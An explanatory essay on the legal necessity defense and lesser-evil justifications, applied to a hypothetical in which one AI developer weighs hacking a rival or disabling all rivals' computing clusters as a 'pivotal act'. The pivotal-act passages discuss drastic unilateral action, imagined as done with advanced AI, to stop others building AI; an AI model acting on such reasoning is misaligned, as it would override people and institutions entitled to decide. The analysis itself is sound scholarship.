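# The necessity defense and private lesser-evil justifications for breaking the law

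## What the necessity defense is, and the act it is asked to cover

The necessity defense lets a court acquit a defendant who broke the law to avert a greater harm that she could not have averted lawfully. For example, a hiker caught in a blizzard might break the lock on an empty cabin, burn the owner's firewood and stay until the storm passes. Damaging property and entering a building without permission are ordinarily crimes, but few people would want a court to convict her. Under the necessity defense, she admits what she did and argues that breaking in was a lesser evil than staying out in the storm. The defense is therefore also commonly called "choice of evils."

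Legislators write criminal statutes in general terms and cannot list every emergency. The official commentary on Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§703-302 Choice of evils* gives the example of a motorist who drives at night without proper lights to summon help for a fire. It says the defense probably matches what lawmakers want, since they would hardly insist on blind obedience in an emergency. American judges took a similar view in the 1810 case of the *William Gray*. A storm drove a ship into Antigua despite a federal embargo on the West Indies, and the governor there made the captain sell his cargo before he could leave. The embargo statute had no exception for bad weather. *The Necessity Defense* recounts that the court cleared the captain anyway, on a principle recognized "from time immemorial."

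The scope of the defense depends on where the defendant is tried. The textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* reports, in *§ 22.02 General Rules*, one count of 44 American jurisdictions that recognize some version of it, with substantial differences among them. The law professor Michael Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any version. Both can be true because judges may recognize a defense that no legislature has enacted. Written versions range from a model statute that is generous to defendants to a California jury instruction that is much less so.

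### The Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors, adopted the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a model for legislatures, with no legal force of its own. In the foreword to the *Model Penal Code* (1985), an edition with explanatory notes, the chief drafter Herbert Wechsler counted thirty-four state codes that it had influenced. Friedman (2024), in *Silent Revolution*, quotes a later figure of forty or so jurisdictions, none of which adopted the whole Code. Hoffheimer calls the Code's version of the necessity defense "bad law almost everywhere," since most legislatures declined to enact the defense and the rest significantly restricted it. Section 3.02, which contains the defense, is therefore close to the best that an American defendant could hope for, and she would usually get less.

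Section 3.02 first requires the actor to believe that his conduct is necessary to avoid a harm or evil to himself or to another. An honest belief is enough at this point, even if it is mistaken. "Necessary" implies that there is no legal alternative, meaning a lawful course that a reasonable person would have taken instead. For example, a hiker who knows that there is a staffed shelter fifty yards up the trail does not believe that she needs to break a lock. "Another" means another person, and a Hawaii court applying that state's close copy of section 3.02 held in 1980 that a dolphin does not qualify.

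Clause (a) requires proportionality, meaning that the harm avoided must be greater than the harm that the law defining the offense aims to prevent. The hiker easily meets this requirement because her life outweighs the owner's security in his property. Carolina Academic Press's *§ 22.05 Model Penal Code* (2022), from the same textbook, explains that the judge or the jury (the Code leaves open which) ranks the harms, rather than the defendant. A hiker who sincerely valued her camera above the cabin, and smashed the door to keep the camera dry, would probably have no defense.

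Clause (b) removes the defense where the Code, or the law defining the offense, already provides an exception or defense for the specific situation. Clause (c) removes it where it is otherwise plain that the legislature meant to exclude it. Together they amount to legislative preclusion, which means a defendant cannot reopen in court a conflict of values that the legislature has already settled.

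Under subsection (2), an actor can lose the defense if he was reckless or negligent in bringing about the emergency (antecedent fault) or in judging that his conduct was necessary. He loses it only against charges for which that degree of fault is enough to convict. An actor is reckless if he consciously runs a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if he should have seen such a risk and did not. The textbook's example is a man who recklessly starts a fire that threatens several homes and then deliberately burns another person's property. The defense covers the deliberate burning, but prosecutors can still charge him with a crime of recklessness for starting the fire.

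Section 3.02 omits several limits that judges had applied at common law, the body of law built up in court decisions. It does not require the harm to be imminent, meaning about to happen. The danger need not come from natural forces or threaten bodily harm. Even a killing can qualify, and the Code's official commentary calls it "particularly unfortunate" to deny the defense in appropriate homicide cases.

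The Code also favors the defendant on the burden of proof. Once he points to some evidence of necessity, the prosecution must disprove the defense beyond a reasonable doubt. An acquittal does not stop the cabin's owner from suing him in tort for the damage to the door.

### California's jury instruction

California judges explain the defense to juries in the words of the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). The defendant must prove six things:

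1. She acted in an emergency to prevent a significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Each item must be proved by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. "Evil" can be read somewhat broadly. In *In re Eichorn* (1998), a California appeals court held that a homeless man who had broken an ordinance against sleeping in park areas was entitled to the instruction, because lack of sleep is arguably a significant evil and he could not afford to sleep anywhere else.

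The word "emergency" in the first item has no counterpart in section 3.02. States that borrowed from the Code differ on whether the harm must be imminent. Section 503 of the *Pennsylvania Crimes Code* follows the Code almost word for word and likewise has no such requirement, while Hawaii's legislature added "imminent" before "harm or evil."

The two texts differ more sharply on the defendant's belief. Suppose the hiker mistakes a light snowfall for a blizzard, which no sensible person would do. In California she fails the fifth item and loses the defense. Under the Code she keeps it against a charge of purposely damaging the cabin, and loses it only if prosecutors can find an offense for which negligence is enough. The texts differ in much the same way if she brought the emergency on herself by setting out despite a storm warning. The Code then exposes her only to charges of recklessness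 or negligence. California's sixth item denies her the defense entirely if she substantially contributed to the emergency, and its wording does not mention fault.

The burden of proof could matter more than any of this. If a jury cannot decide whether the harm would have happened, it must acquit under the Code but convict in California. This doubt is common when a defendant claims to have prevented a disaster, because there is little evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

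The rule in federal courts in the western states is closer to California's than to the Code's. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction for those courts, *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, requires the defendant to prove, again by a preponderance of the evidence, that he chose the lesser evil, acted reasonably to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected his conduct to prevent it, and had no other reasonable legal alternative. The title classifies necessity as an excuse, whereas the Code classifies it as a justification, which means that the act itself was permissible.

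### Neighboring ideas

Self-defense covers force against an attacker. Under section 3.04 of the Code, the force must be immediately necessary to protect the actor against another person's unlawful force "on the present occasion." Section 3.05 similarly permits force to protect a third person. The cabin's owner has attacked nobody, so the hiker needs a different defense.

Duress requires a threat from another person, so it does not cover the hiker, whom nobody told to break the lock. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3402. Duress or Threats* requires an immediate danger that comes with a demand, direct or implied, to commit the crime. The Code's test is whether a person of reasonable firmness would have been unable to resist.

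Civil disobedience is openly breaking the law in protest, usually by someone who wants to change a law or policy and is prepared to be punished. It is not in itself a legal defense. According to Hawaii's official commentary, defendants have no defense on the ground that they thought a statute immoral or unwise. Protesters also plead necessity, but California's courts refuse that defense to people who try to interfere with another person's constitutional right, such as demonstrators at an abortion clinic.

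Jury nullification happens when jurors acquit a defendant they believe is guilty under the law as the judge explained it. The prosecution cannot appeal the acquittal, but defendants have no right to nullification, and it sets no precedent for later cases.

### Pivotal acts

The hiker breaks a lock to save one life. Some people who work on the dangers of advanced AI have discussed a far more extreme case, which they call a pivotal act. This is a single drastic act, usually imagined as done with advanced AI, that removes the risk of AI catastrophe for a long time.

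The term's official meaning is slightly different. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend), defines pivotal acts as actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is narrow to stop people from calling any useful research pivotal. Curing cancer does not count, because it would leave the problem of dangerous AI unchanged. Researchers once used "pivotal" for both good and bad decisive events, but since late 2021 they have used it only for good ones, which "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win." The entry's candidates include making humans much more intelligent, and building a limited AI that prevents every hostile superintelligence from arising, with only "acceptable" collateral damage.

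Under that definition, a pivotal act need not be illegal. A company that found a safe way to raise human intelligence might break no law. The legal trouble comes with proposed pivotal acts that work by stopping other people. The best-known argument for these is in *AGI Ruin*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022).

He argues that the technology will spread, because GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems, are everywhere, and knowledge of the algorithms keeps improving and getting published. By his estimate, two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), five others will be able to as well. If the powerful developers all hold back together, they only delay the danger, unless progress in hardware and software stops completely worldwide. Building a weak and safe system does not help either, because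 someone else will build a strong one. He concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it to do something powerful enough to prevent everyone else from building a version that kills us.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs." He says he does not advocate doing this, and uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take. He writes that all known pivotal acts lie outside the Overton window, the range of proposals the public is willing to consider.

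This argument contains two elements of the necessity defense. The claim that joint restraint only delays the end is a claim that no legal alternative would work, and the claim that the world is at stake is a claim of proportionality. Both are open to challenge. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that humanity could turn onto a safer path through many acts by many people and institutions. The essay concedes that this would require more coordination than a single act, but argues that it may be more feasible and would involve less extreme risk-taking.

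A private developer who burned the world's GPUs, or did anything similar, would be destroying other people's property. A company has no authority to order its competitors to stop work, at home or abroad. If they refuse, it can stop them only by breaking into their computers or wrecking their equipment, and both are crimes in the United States and most other places. A government could at least try to reach the same result by statute, court order or treaty.

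### Developer A and developer B

Suppose that two private companies, A and B, both build advanced AI systems, and that A believes B will release a catastrophically dangerous system in 30 days. A is considering four acts:

1. **Publish B's confidential safety evidence.** Depending on how A came by the evidence, this could be a breach of contract or a theft of trade secrets.
2. **Destroy its own model in breach of a court order.** This is contempt of court, even though the model is A's property.
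3. **Break into B's computers and disable the system,** at a property loss of $10 billion and some risk to bystanders. This is computer intrusion and criminal damage.
4. **Disable every rival's large computing clusters worldwide and keep them disabled.** This repeats the offenses of act 3 against many victims, under the laws of many countries.

These facts establish what A believes but not whether A is right, and A will not know that either on the day it has to choose. In thirty days, A could call a regulator or go before a judge, though it could claim that neither would act in time. If A honestly believes its forecast but made it carelessly, it matters whether the Code or California's instruction applies. Section 3.02 of the Code can still allow the defense against a charge of purposely damaging B's computers, while California's instruction does not.

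The acts also differ in how they are supposed to work. Publication prevents the release only if someone with lawful power reads the evidence and steps in. Destroying A's own model affects B's release only if B's system relies on that model, which A would have to show. Act 3 stops the release directly, but it stops only one company. On Yudkowsky's reasoning that is too little, because another laboratory or an open-source group would build the same thing within a year or so. Act 4, the pivotal act, answers his objection because it applies indefinitely to every rival, including companies that have no dangerous system and no plans for one.

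## Whether necessity justifies the act or only excuses the actor

The hiker goes free whether a court treats necessity as a justification or as an excuse. The distinction could matter more to other people, such as a friend who hands her a crowbar, or the cabin's owner if he is inside and wants to push her back into the snow.

If the hiker claims a justification, she defends the act itself, arguing that breaking in was permissible and that anyone in her position could have done the same. If she claims an excuse, she concedes that breaking in was wrong but argues that nobody can fairly blame her for it, perhaps because she was too cold and frightened to do anything else. The standard example of an excuse is insanity. When an insane man attacks a stranger, a court acquits him because of his condition, though nobody thinks the attack was all right.

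### Helpers and targets

The law professor George Fletcher argued in *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978) that the distinction between justification and excuse largely settles what other people may do. Husak (1989), in *Justifications and the Criminal Liability of Accessories*, quotes the book's claim that excuses are "always personal to the actor." Justifications, by contrast, extend to everyone who knows the relevant facts. Fletcher's encyclopedia article *Excuse* gives self-defense as an example. If a victim may fight off an attacker, a passerby may do it for her.

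If the hiker's act is justified, a friend who gives her a crowbar has helped with a lawful act and commits no crime. If she is only excused, because she panicked, the friend has helped with a wrongful act. He did not panic, so he needs an excuse of his own.

The cabin's owner may push out a hiker who has only an excuse, but he has to put up with one whose break-in is justified. This follows from Fletcher's point, in a companion article, *Justification*, that Western legal systems generally allow self-defense only against unlawful attacks. A suspect may not fight off a police officer making a valid arrest, because the officer's force is justified. The insane man's victim may fight back, because an excused attack is still unlawful.

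Fletcher uses these consequences to classify hard cases. In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), a California court recognized a defense for escaping from prison to avoid a threatened rape. If such an escape is justified, Fletcher argues, the guards have no right to stop it. He thinks most people would say guards may and should stop prisoners from fleeing even dire conditions, so he concludes that the defense must be an excuse. Professor Gardner starts from the same case but accepts that these prisoners have a right to escape. Both assume that nobody may resist a justified act, and they disagree only about whether the guards may stop the escape.

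### Whether both sides can be justified

Husak rejects that shared assumption, which he divides into a weak and a strong version. On the weak version, if one person is justified in doing something, nobody else can be justified in stopping him. On the strong version, one side in every conflict must be justified. His counterexample is two passengers on the *Titanic* who reach a lifeboat at the same moment and fight over its one free place. A bystander may have no good reason to help either, but it does not follow that either is guilty of assault, and Husak thinks both are justified.

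Fletcher uses "justified" to mean right and proper, while Husak uses it to mean only permissible. Husak argues that a criminal court needs to know only whether the act was permissible, because a defendant who did something permissible broke no legal duty and should go free, whether or not she deserves praise. Fletcher argues mainly that the law exists to suppress violence, so it has to determine which side other people should join. Husak replies that the law often takes no side in private disputes. He also finds the argument circular, because it defends a definition by its usefulness in deciding when to intervene, and he and Fletcher disagree about that usefulness.

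Husak anticipates another reply, that the passengers' acts are compatible because both can try for the seat, even though only one can get it. He calls it arbitrary to limit justification to trying. Under that limit, the prison guards could be justified in trying to stop an escape but not in stopping one.

Everyday policing supports Husak. American police may arrest someone on probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe she has committed a crime. An officer who finds the hiker forcing the lock, and knows nothing about her situation, can lawfully arrest her even if a court later decides her act was justified. German law offers a partial parallel. T. Markus Funk describes it as permitting prisoners to escape, yet the police may capture and return them.

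However, the lifeboat case gives little support to a defendant who acts for the benefit of strangers. Each passenger is fighting for his own life, and Husak permits this because he thinks the law should not demand so large a sacrifice. He would also permit a mother to divert a runaway tram from her infant toward a stranger, but a passerby with no tie to the child could not claim the same permission. Husak grants that the law should encourage others to help with an act that is justified because it does more good than harm. The Code frames necessity as an impartial claim of this kind.

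### How legal systems divide

The Model Penal Code's necessity section has the heading "Justification Generally," but according to the textbook chapter *Justification versus Excuse*, its drafters doubted that they could draw a sensible line between justifications and excuses, and thought the distinction was not worth the added complexity. The Code also protects an actor whose belief is mistaken, which Fletcher thinks a justification cannot do. In his view, a woman who injures a man she mistakes for an attacker has at most an excuse, because her mistake cannot give her a right to hurt an innocent person. It would therefore be risky to infer from the heading that B has to let A in.

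The Supreme Court of Canada treated necessity as an excuse in *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984). A ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed mechanical trouble in bad weather, and it ran aground after the crew sought shelter on the Canadian coast. The captain feared that it would capsize and had the cargo unloaded. Prosecutors charged the men with importing marijuana and possessing it for trafficking, and a jury acquitted them. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court that there should be a new trial, faulting the trial judge for not directing the jurors to consider whether the men had a reasonable legal alternative. It also held that the smugglers' criminal purpose did not in itself bar the defense.

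Justice Brian Dickson, writing for four of the five judges, refused to treat necessity as a justification for two reasons, which Donald Galloway sets out in *Necessity as a Justification*. The first is that courts should not second-guess the legislature about the merits of a criminal prohibition. The second is that no legal system can let a person break the law because "in his view the law conflicted with some higher social value." Dickson instead excused acts that are morally involuntary. His example, which is close to the hiker's case, is a lost climber who is about to freeze to death and breaks into a mountain cabin. The climber could physically stop himself, but his choice is "remorselessly compelled by normal human instincts." Dickson added that the harm done must be smaller than the harm avoided.

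Galloway's best objection concerns a climber who is in no danger and breaks in to save somebody else. Dickson's test gives him a defense only if instinct compelled him, but then there is no reason to praise him. Galloway thinks people would acquit this climber because he made a good decision, which is a reason to call the act justified. He also finds it odd to require that the crime be both the better of two options and the only realistic one. Berger, in *A Choice Among Values*, likewise rejects moral involuntariness and argues that necessity is a justification. Justice Bertha Wilson, who wrote separately in *Perka*, would have kept a justification for people who break one law to fulfill a conflicting legal duty. That would not obviously help A, because wanting to save strangers is not the same as having a legal duty to save them.

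German law recognizes necessity both as a justification and as an excuse. Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, in the English text in the University of Nottingham's *Necessity*, a person "does not act unlawfully" if he averts an imminent danger to himself or another that he cannot avert otherwise. The interest he protects must substantially outweigh the one he harms, and the act must be an adequate means of averting the danger. German judges recognized this justification in 1927, and the legislature wrote it into the code of 1975. Section 35 excuses a person whose act remains unlawful, but only if he was protecting himself, a relative or someone else close to him. It does not require him to choose the lesser evil. Fletcher thinks German judges could have considered this excuse for the shipwrecked sailors in *Dudley and Stephens*, whom an English court convicted of murder for killing and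 eating a companion.

English judges developed a defense called duress of circumstances in the 1980s. In *R v Martin* (1989), a disqualified driver said he drove his stepson to work because his wife had threatened to kill herself if he did not. The Court of Appeal held that a jury should have heard his defense. Duress of circumstances applies if the defendant acted out of a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, and if a sober person of reasonable firmness would have done the same. It does not cover murder. The comparison with a person of reasonable firmness belongs to the theory of excuse, but the court also required the defendant to act reasonably and proportionately, which sounds more like justification.

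### Whether B must let A in

Suppose A carries out act 3 and B's security staff notice A's engineer inside their network. If the law justifies the intrusion and Fletcher is right about what follows, the staff would wrong A by forcing the engineer out, as would police officers who know the facts. The contractor who wrote A's intrusion software would commit no crime, nor would a B employee who leaked a password to help. Any other company with the same evidence could also attack B.

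This consequence matters mainly if B's staff do something that would otherwise be a crime, such as tackling an intruder in the server room or breaking into A's computers to end the attack. Most of what they would do in response is revoke passwords, disconnect servers and restore the system from a backup. They need no defense for that, because B may ordinarily do what it likes with its own computers, and a permission for A to break in does not by itself oblige B to keep the connection open. The consequence is therefore a weaker reason to reject the justification than it would be if B had to let a competitor destroy $10 billion of property because of a forecast.

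Fletcher's rule against resisting a justified act is tolerable if A is right and everyone knows it. If B is a guard who knows that the system will kill large numbers of people within a month, B has no obvious claim to use force to protect its release. The rule is harder to accept when A is wrong, or when nobody on the scene can tell. For Fletcher, justification depends on the actual facts, so a mistaken A has at most an excuse and B may resist. The Model Penal Code starts from what A believes, so a mistaken A could still have a justification. A court that combined the Code's test with Fletcher's rule would leave B with no right to use force against A's honest mistake.

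Husak offers a way to avoid this. He finds it odd for a theory of permissible action to depend on facts nobody could have known at the time, because people cannot follow such a theory when they have to choose. If a court judges both sides on the best information they had, A might be justified in breaking in and B's staff justified in throwing A out. The police could arrest the engineer on probable cause, and A could not lawfully use force against them.

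The consequences for B are therefore a reason to define the justification narrowly, but they do not require a court to reject it. Section 34 of the German code is a reasonable model. It requires the protected interest to substantially outweigh the owner's, which makes sense if he has to put up with the loss of his property. It also requires weighing the degree of danger, so A could not compare the end of the world with $10 billion and ignore how likely the catastrophe was.

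### The board and the engineer

An excuse would leave B free to defend itself, which makes it the safer theory for everyone except A. A would struggle to qualify because a company cannot freeze or panic. Its directors read a forecast, take advice and vote, and in the hypothetical they have thirty days. Fletcher points out in *Excuse* that a person who breaks the law expecting to be excused gives the court a good argument against excusing him, because his planning is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had no real choice. A memo from A's lawyers predicting that the excuse would succeed might therefore help to defeat it, whereas a careful memo about the danger and the lawful alternatives would help A to argue for a justification, as evidence that the board had weighed the harms.

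A could reply that courts already attribute human states of mind to companies. Under the Model Penal Code, a company can be guilty of a crime that its board authorized, and the directors' intentions count as its own, so perhaps their fear should count too. A could also argue that Dickson's test is less psychological than it sounds. The case summary *Perka v The Queen* quotes him as asking whether the person had any "other viable or reasonable choice available," and a board can lack reasonable choices even if no director is afraid. This second point is fair, and it fits Galloway's complaint that Dickson disguised a judgment about how people should act as a description of instinct. But if a court acquits A because a sensible board would have done the same, it has approved of the decision, and Dickson refused to let necessity work that way.

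A justification suits a company better than an excuse does. The Code defines "actor" to include a corporation where relevant, so A could at least invoke section 3.02, relying on its directors' belief that the act was necessary. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), a civil case about distributing medical marijuana, an organization argued necessity before the US Supreme Court. The Court rejected the argument because of the federal drug statute, and did not have to decide whether organizations in general can plead necessity.

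The engineer who runs the intrusion software is at least a human being who can be afraid. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, it would kill him and his children, so he could try to claim an excuse under section 35 of the German code. Saving strangers would not be enough because, as Fletcher explains, people who step in for strangers are usually thought to do so freely. The engineer would still have to explain why he spent days preparing the attack when he could have refused or gone to the authorities. He would not have a defense of duress merely because his manager told him to do it, since neither company has threatened to hurt him.

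If necessity justifies a program that a company's directors ordered, the employee who ran it shares the justification. If the directors somehow persuade a court to excuse them instead, the employee does not share the excuse, and prosecutors could convict him after failing to convict them.

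## The lesser-evil justification in moral philosophy

To claim a justification, A needs a reason to think that breaking in was permissible. The most promising one is what moral philosophers call a lesser-evil justification, the claim that infringing someone's rights is permissible because it prevents a much greater harm to others. In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Most people think she may divert it, although the workman has done nothing wrong and still has his right not to be killed.

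### Lesser evils and liability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes a lesser-evil justification from a liability justification. Suppose a jealous man tries to murder his rival, who can save himself only by killing the attacker. The rival may kill him, even though killing one person to save one is not a lesser evil. The killing is justified because the attacker is liable, meaning that he has no right not to be killed in those circumstances. Many philosophers think he forfeited the right by attacking, while others think he never had a right that covered the situation.

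Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, illustrates the difference between lesser-evil and liability justifications with a man who rushes to save an infant from falling off a precipice and knocks over a bystander, bruising his ribs. The rescuer owes the bystander an apology or compensation, whereas somebody who kills a villain to save the villain's victim owes nothing to the villain's estate. The two justifications also count harms differently. If fifty villains attack one victim, all fifty are liable, and a villain is no less liable if he is a surgeon whose five patients will die without him. If the bystander is the surgeon, the lesser-evil justification has to take the harm to his patients into account.

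A would have much less to justify if it could show that B is liable. This is easy if B knows that its system is deadly and plans to release it anyway, but harder if B tested the system carefully and reasonably concluded that it was safe. On one theory, only blameworthy people are liable, so B is not liable in the second case. The philosopher Jeff McMahan defends a broader theory, on which a careful driver is liable if her well-maintained car goes out of control and threatens a pedestrian, because she chose to drive and knew that driving is risky. B likewise chose to build something it knew to be risky. These theories are mainly about killing and injuring people, but it would be odd if B's computers had more protection than the driver's life.

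Even if B is liable, the bystanders whom act 3 puts at risk are not. Most of A's targets in act 4 are not liable either, because they have no dangerous system. A needs a lesser-evil justification for harming them and the bystanders.

The distinction also affects what B may do if A is wrong about the danger. Jonathan Quong argues that a person is liable to defensive force only if she treats someone as lacking a right that he actually has. A could say that it recognized B's rights but thought the danger outweighed them. David Clark (2026), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that on Quong's theory, people who wrongly believe they have a lesser-evil justification are never liable. The objection is convincing in A's case, because a company that attacks a harmless competitor should be liable to defensive force even if it admits that the competitor has rights.

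### The cabin

The hiker's case comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977), in which a backpacker breaks a window, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture. Feinberg thinks she is justified in doing all this but has still infringed the owner's rights.

He uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right to explain how both can be true. A person infringes a right by doing something it forbids, and violates it if the infringement is wrong. The backpacker infringes the owner's property right without violating it. If a right is absolute in Thomson's sense, every infringement of it is also a violation.

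Some philosophers would say instead that the owner's right contains an exception for emergencies, so the backpacker infringed nothing. Feinberg replies that she owes the owner compensation for the window, the food and the furniture, for the same reason that a borrower must return what he borrowed. If the owner had no right against her, she might pity him or give him something out of charity, but she would owe him nothing.

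This is good evidence for Feinberg's view, though someone who thinks rights have built-in exceptions can answer it. The owner's right, stated in full, might forbid people to use the cabin unless he consents or, in an emergency, they pay him afterwards. A backpacker who takes shelter in an emergency and later pays would not infringe that right. In discussing the right to life, Feinberg raises a more general objection to rights with built-in exceptions. He argues that nobody has managed to state one in full, and that people who agree on the short version would quarrel endlessly over the exceptions.

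### The argument and its premises

Applied to act 3, the lesser-evil argument runs as follows:

1. Rights have weight, but they are not absolute.
2. If infringing a right averts enough harm, the harm averted outweighs the right.
3. Breaking into B's computers would avert that much harm.
4. Therefore, A may break in.

**Rights are not absolute.** Immanuel Kant denied that there is a right of necessity in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). His example is a shipwrecked man who pushes another man off a plank to save himself. Kant thought that necessity could not make this wrong act lawful, but that a court could not punish it either, because the threat of execution is less frightening than the certainty of drowning. His verdict is plausible for a man who kills an innocent person to save himself, but much less so for the backpacker, who would have to freeze to death next to a pile of firewood.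 Kant was discussing an alleged right to kill, so he may not have meant his denial to cover the backpacker's case.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, which limit what people may do to one another in pursuit of any goal. In a footnote, he left open whether people may violate these constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror." *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes him for sliding between the claim that rights constrain us "to some extent" and the claim that they constrain us "entirely." An argument for the weaker claim is compatible with the first premise. Human extinction would be such a horror if anything is, so even Nozick's theory does not clearly forbid act 3.

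The legal philosopher Michael Moore believes that preventing enough harm justifies violating a right. He calls himself a threshold deontologist. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they have better results than the alternatives. Alexander (2000) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* that, on Moore's view, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture or death, but torture becomes permissible, and perhaps mandatory, if enough people are in danger.

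Larry Alexander thinks any such threshold is arbitrary. According to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), he complains that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc" and that desperate deontologists add them to escape counterexamples. Suppose torture is permissible only if it saves at least a thousand lives. If 999 people are in danger and only torture could save them, everyone must let them die. If one more person wanders into the danger, torture becomes permissible, although her life is worth no more than any of the others.

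*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* answers that when obligations conflict, the more stringent one prevails. On this view, the threshold is the point at which the duty to save many people becomes more stringent than the duty not to harm one. Deontologists need a way to settle conflicts between duties anyway, so the threshold is less artificial than Alexander suggests. The threshold might also be vague, just as nobody can name the minute at which evening becomes night, though midnight is certainly night. But vagueness explains only why nobody can locate the threshold. Deontologists also have to explain why rights give way at all, which the appeal to conflicting duties does better.

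Thresholds also require people to add up harms to different victims, which some deontologists refuse to do. They argue that a wrong to one person and a wrong to another do not add up to a greater wrong, because nobody suffers the total. This helps them explain why one may not violate John's rights to stop other people from violating Mary's and Susan's. Alexander and Moore's *Deontological Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if deaths do not add up either, the deaths of the five people on the track are no worse than the death of the workman, and the bystander has no reason to divert the trolley. B could use this theory against A, but only by accepting that the end of humanity is no worse than one death.

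**Act 3 averts enough harm.** A lesser-evil justification requires more than a small net benefit. *The Limits of Self-Defense* says that a defender may kill a bystander as a side effect only if the bystander's loss is "substantially less" than the harm prevented, which rules out killing one person to save another. The end of humanity would be substantially worse than the loss of $10 billion of property, so A would easily meet this requirement if it knew that the catastrophe would happen and that breaking in would prevent it.

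It knows neither. Lazar and Graham (2019) observe in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options* that deontologists seem to be at a disadvantage with decisions under risk, because the best theories of such decisions seem designed for people who judge acts by their consequences. However much A should discount an uncertain catastrophe, it has to count every harm it would cause. If hospitals rely on B's servers, their patients belong in the comparison for the same reason as the surgeon's patients. For act 4, A would have to include everyone who depends on any of its rivals' computing clusters, for as long as it kept the clusters disabled.

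A also has to ask whether it could avert the catastrophe with less damage. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a man who can divert a trolley from five people toward either one stranger or two people he despises. He is willing to save the five only by killing the two. Killing the two is a lesser evil than letting five die, but killing the one stranger would be less evil still. Suppose A could disable B's system by doing $1 billion of damage, but chooses the $10 billion attack because it would also cripple a competitor. The danger from the system might justify the first $1 billion of damage, but it is hard to see how it could justify the other $9 billion.

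### Whether A would have to act

Most philosophers who accept lesser-evil justifications treat them as permissions. They think the bystander may either divert the trolley or leave it alone. Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argues that the bystander is usually required to divert it.

Helen Frowe treats these cases as rescues. People ordinarily have a duty to rescue others unless doing so would burden them too much or violate someone's rights. If the bystander has a lesser-evil justification, diverting the trolley infringes the workman's right without violating it. If pulling the lever also places little burden on her, neither exception applies, and she does wrong by not pulling it.

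If Frowe is right and the first three steps of A's argument succeed, it would be wrong for A *not* to break into B's computers. A's directors could object that they would go to prison and the company would go bankrupt. Those consequences might excuse them from rescuing one stranger, but they are poor reasons to let everyone die, particularly since the directors would die too.

Several philosophers have tried to defend the bystander's freedom to do nothing. *Must we turn the trolley?* (2023) denies that people have a duty to prevent harm whenever they can do so at reasonable cost and without violating rights. It also defends a separate argument, which it credits to Frances Kamm, for the usual view. Gordon-Solmon's *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (2023) likewise criticizes Frowe's argument and defends the option not to act.

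Another reply is that the reasons on each side may be too different to compare exactly. Someone torn between becoming a surgeon and a cellist might find that neither career is better, and a small pay increase for surgeons would not settle the matter. The bystander's choice between saving five people and not killing one could be similar. If so, she may do either, even if there are six people to save instead of five. This explains well why she has a choice when the numbers are small. It works less well when there are hundreds of people on the track, because at some point the reasons to save them clearly outweigh the reasons not to kill one.

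The reply therefore does little to help A. If A had reliable evidence that B's system would kill billions of people, and breaking in would reliably stop it, even someone who thinks Frowe is wrong about the trolley could agree that A must act, so the dispute matters more for smaller disasters.

Many people will find it absurd that a company could have a moral duty to hack its competitor because of a forecast. They can avoid that conclusion without rejecting Frowe's argument by denying that A's forecast is good enough to justify the hack. Any such duty would also apply to anyone else with the same evidence, including B's own engineers. Getting the evidence right matters more under a theory that turns permissions into duties, though who has the standing to judge the evidence is a separate question.

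### What A would owe afterwards

Philosophers use the term "moral residue" for what a person still owes after a justified infringement. The backpacker owes the owner compensation, and Feinberg thinks it would also be appropriate for her to express gratitude and regret. He uses another of Thomson's cases to show that a person can still owe something even after a justified killing. An attacker ties a child to the front of his tank and drives it at a man who can save himself only by destroying the tank. Feinberg thinks the man may fire and would owe the attacker nothing, but would have a strong obligation to set things straight somehow with the child's parents.

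How much A owes after act 3 depends heavily on whether B was liable. If B knowingly planned to release a deadly system, A may owe B nothing, as with the attacker in the tank. If B was innocent, A owes B an apology and compensation for the damage. Injured bystanders have a claim in either case.

Compensation can also affect whether the act was permissible. Rodin distinguishes goods whose loss money can make up for, such as property, from goods such as life. He suggests this helps explain why people are so reluctant to accept intentional killing as a lesser evil. It would be easier to justify destroying B's computers, because A could replace them. That reasoning is much weaker if A has only $1 billion, because B would then bear most of the loss. For act 4, hardly any company could afford to compensate all its rivals for keeping their clusters disabled. Tort law has its own rules about the legal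 duty to pay.

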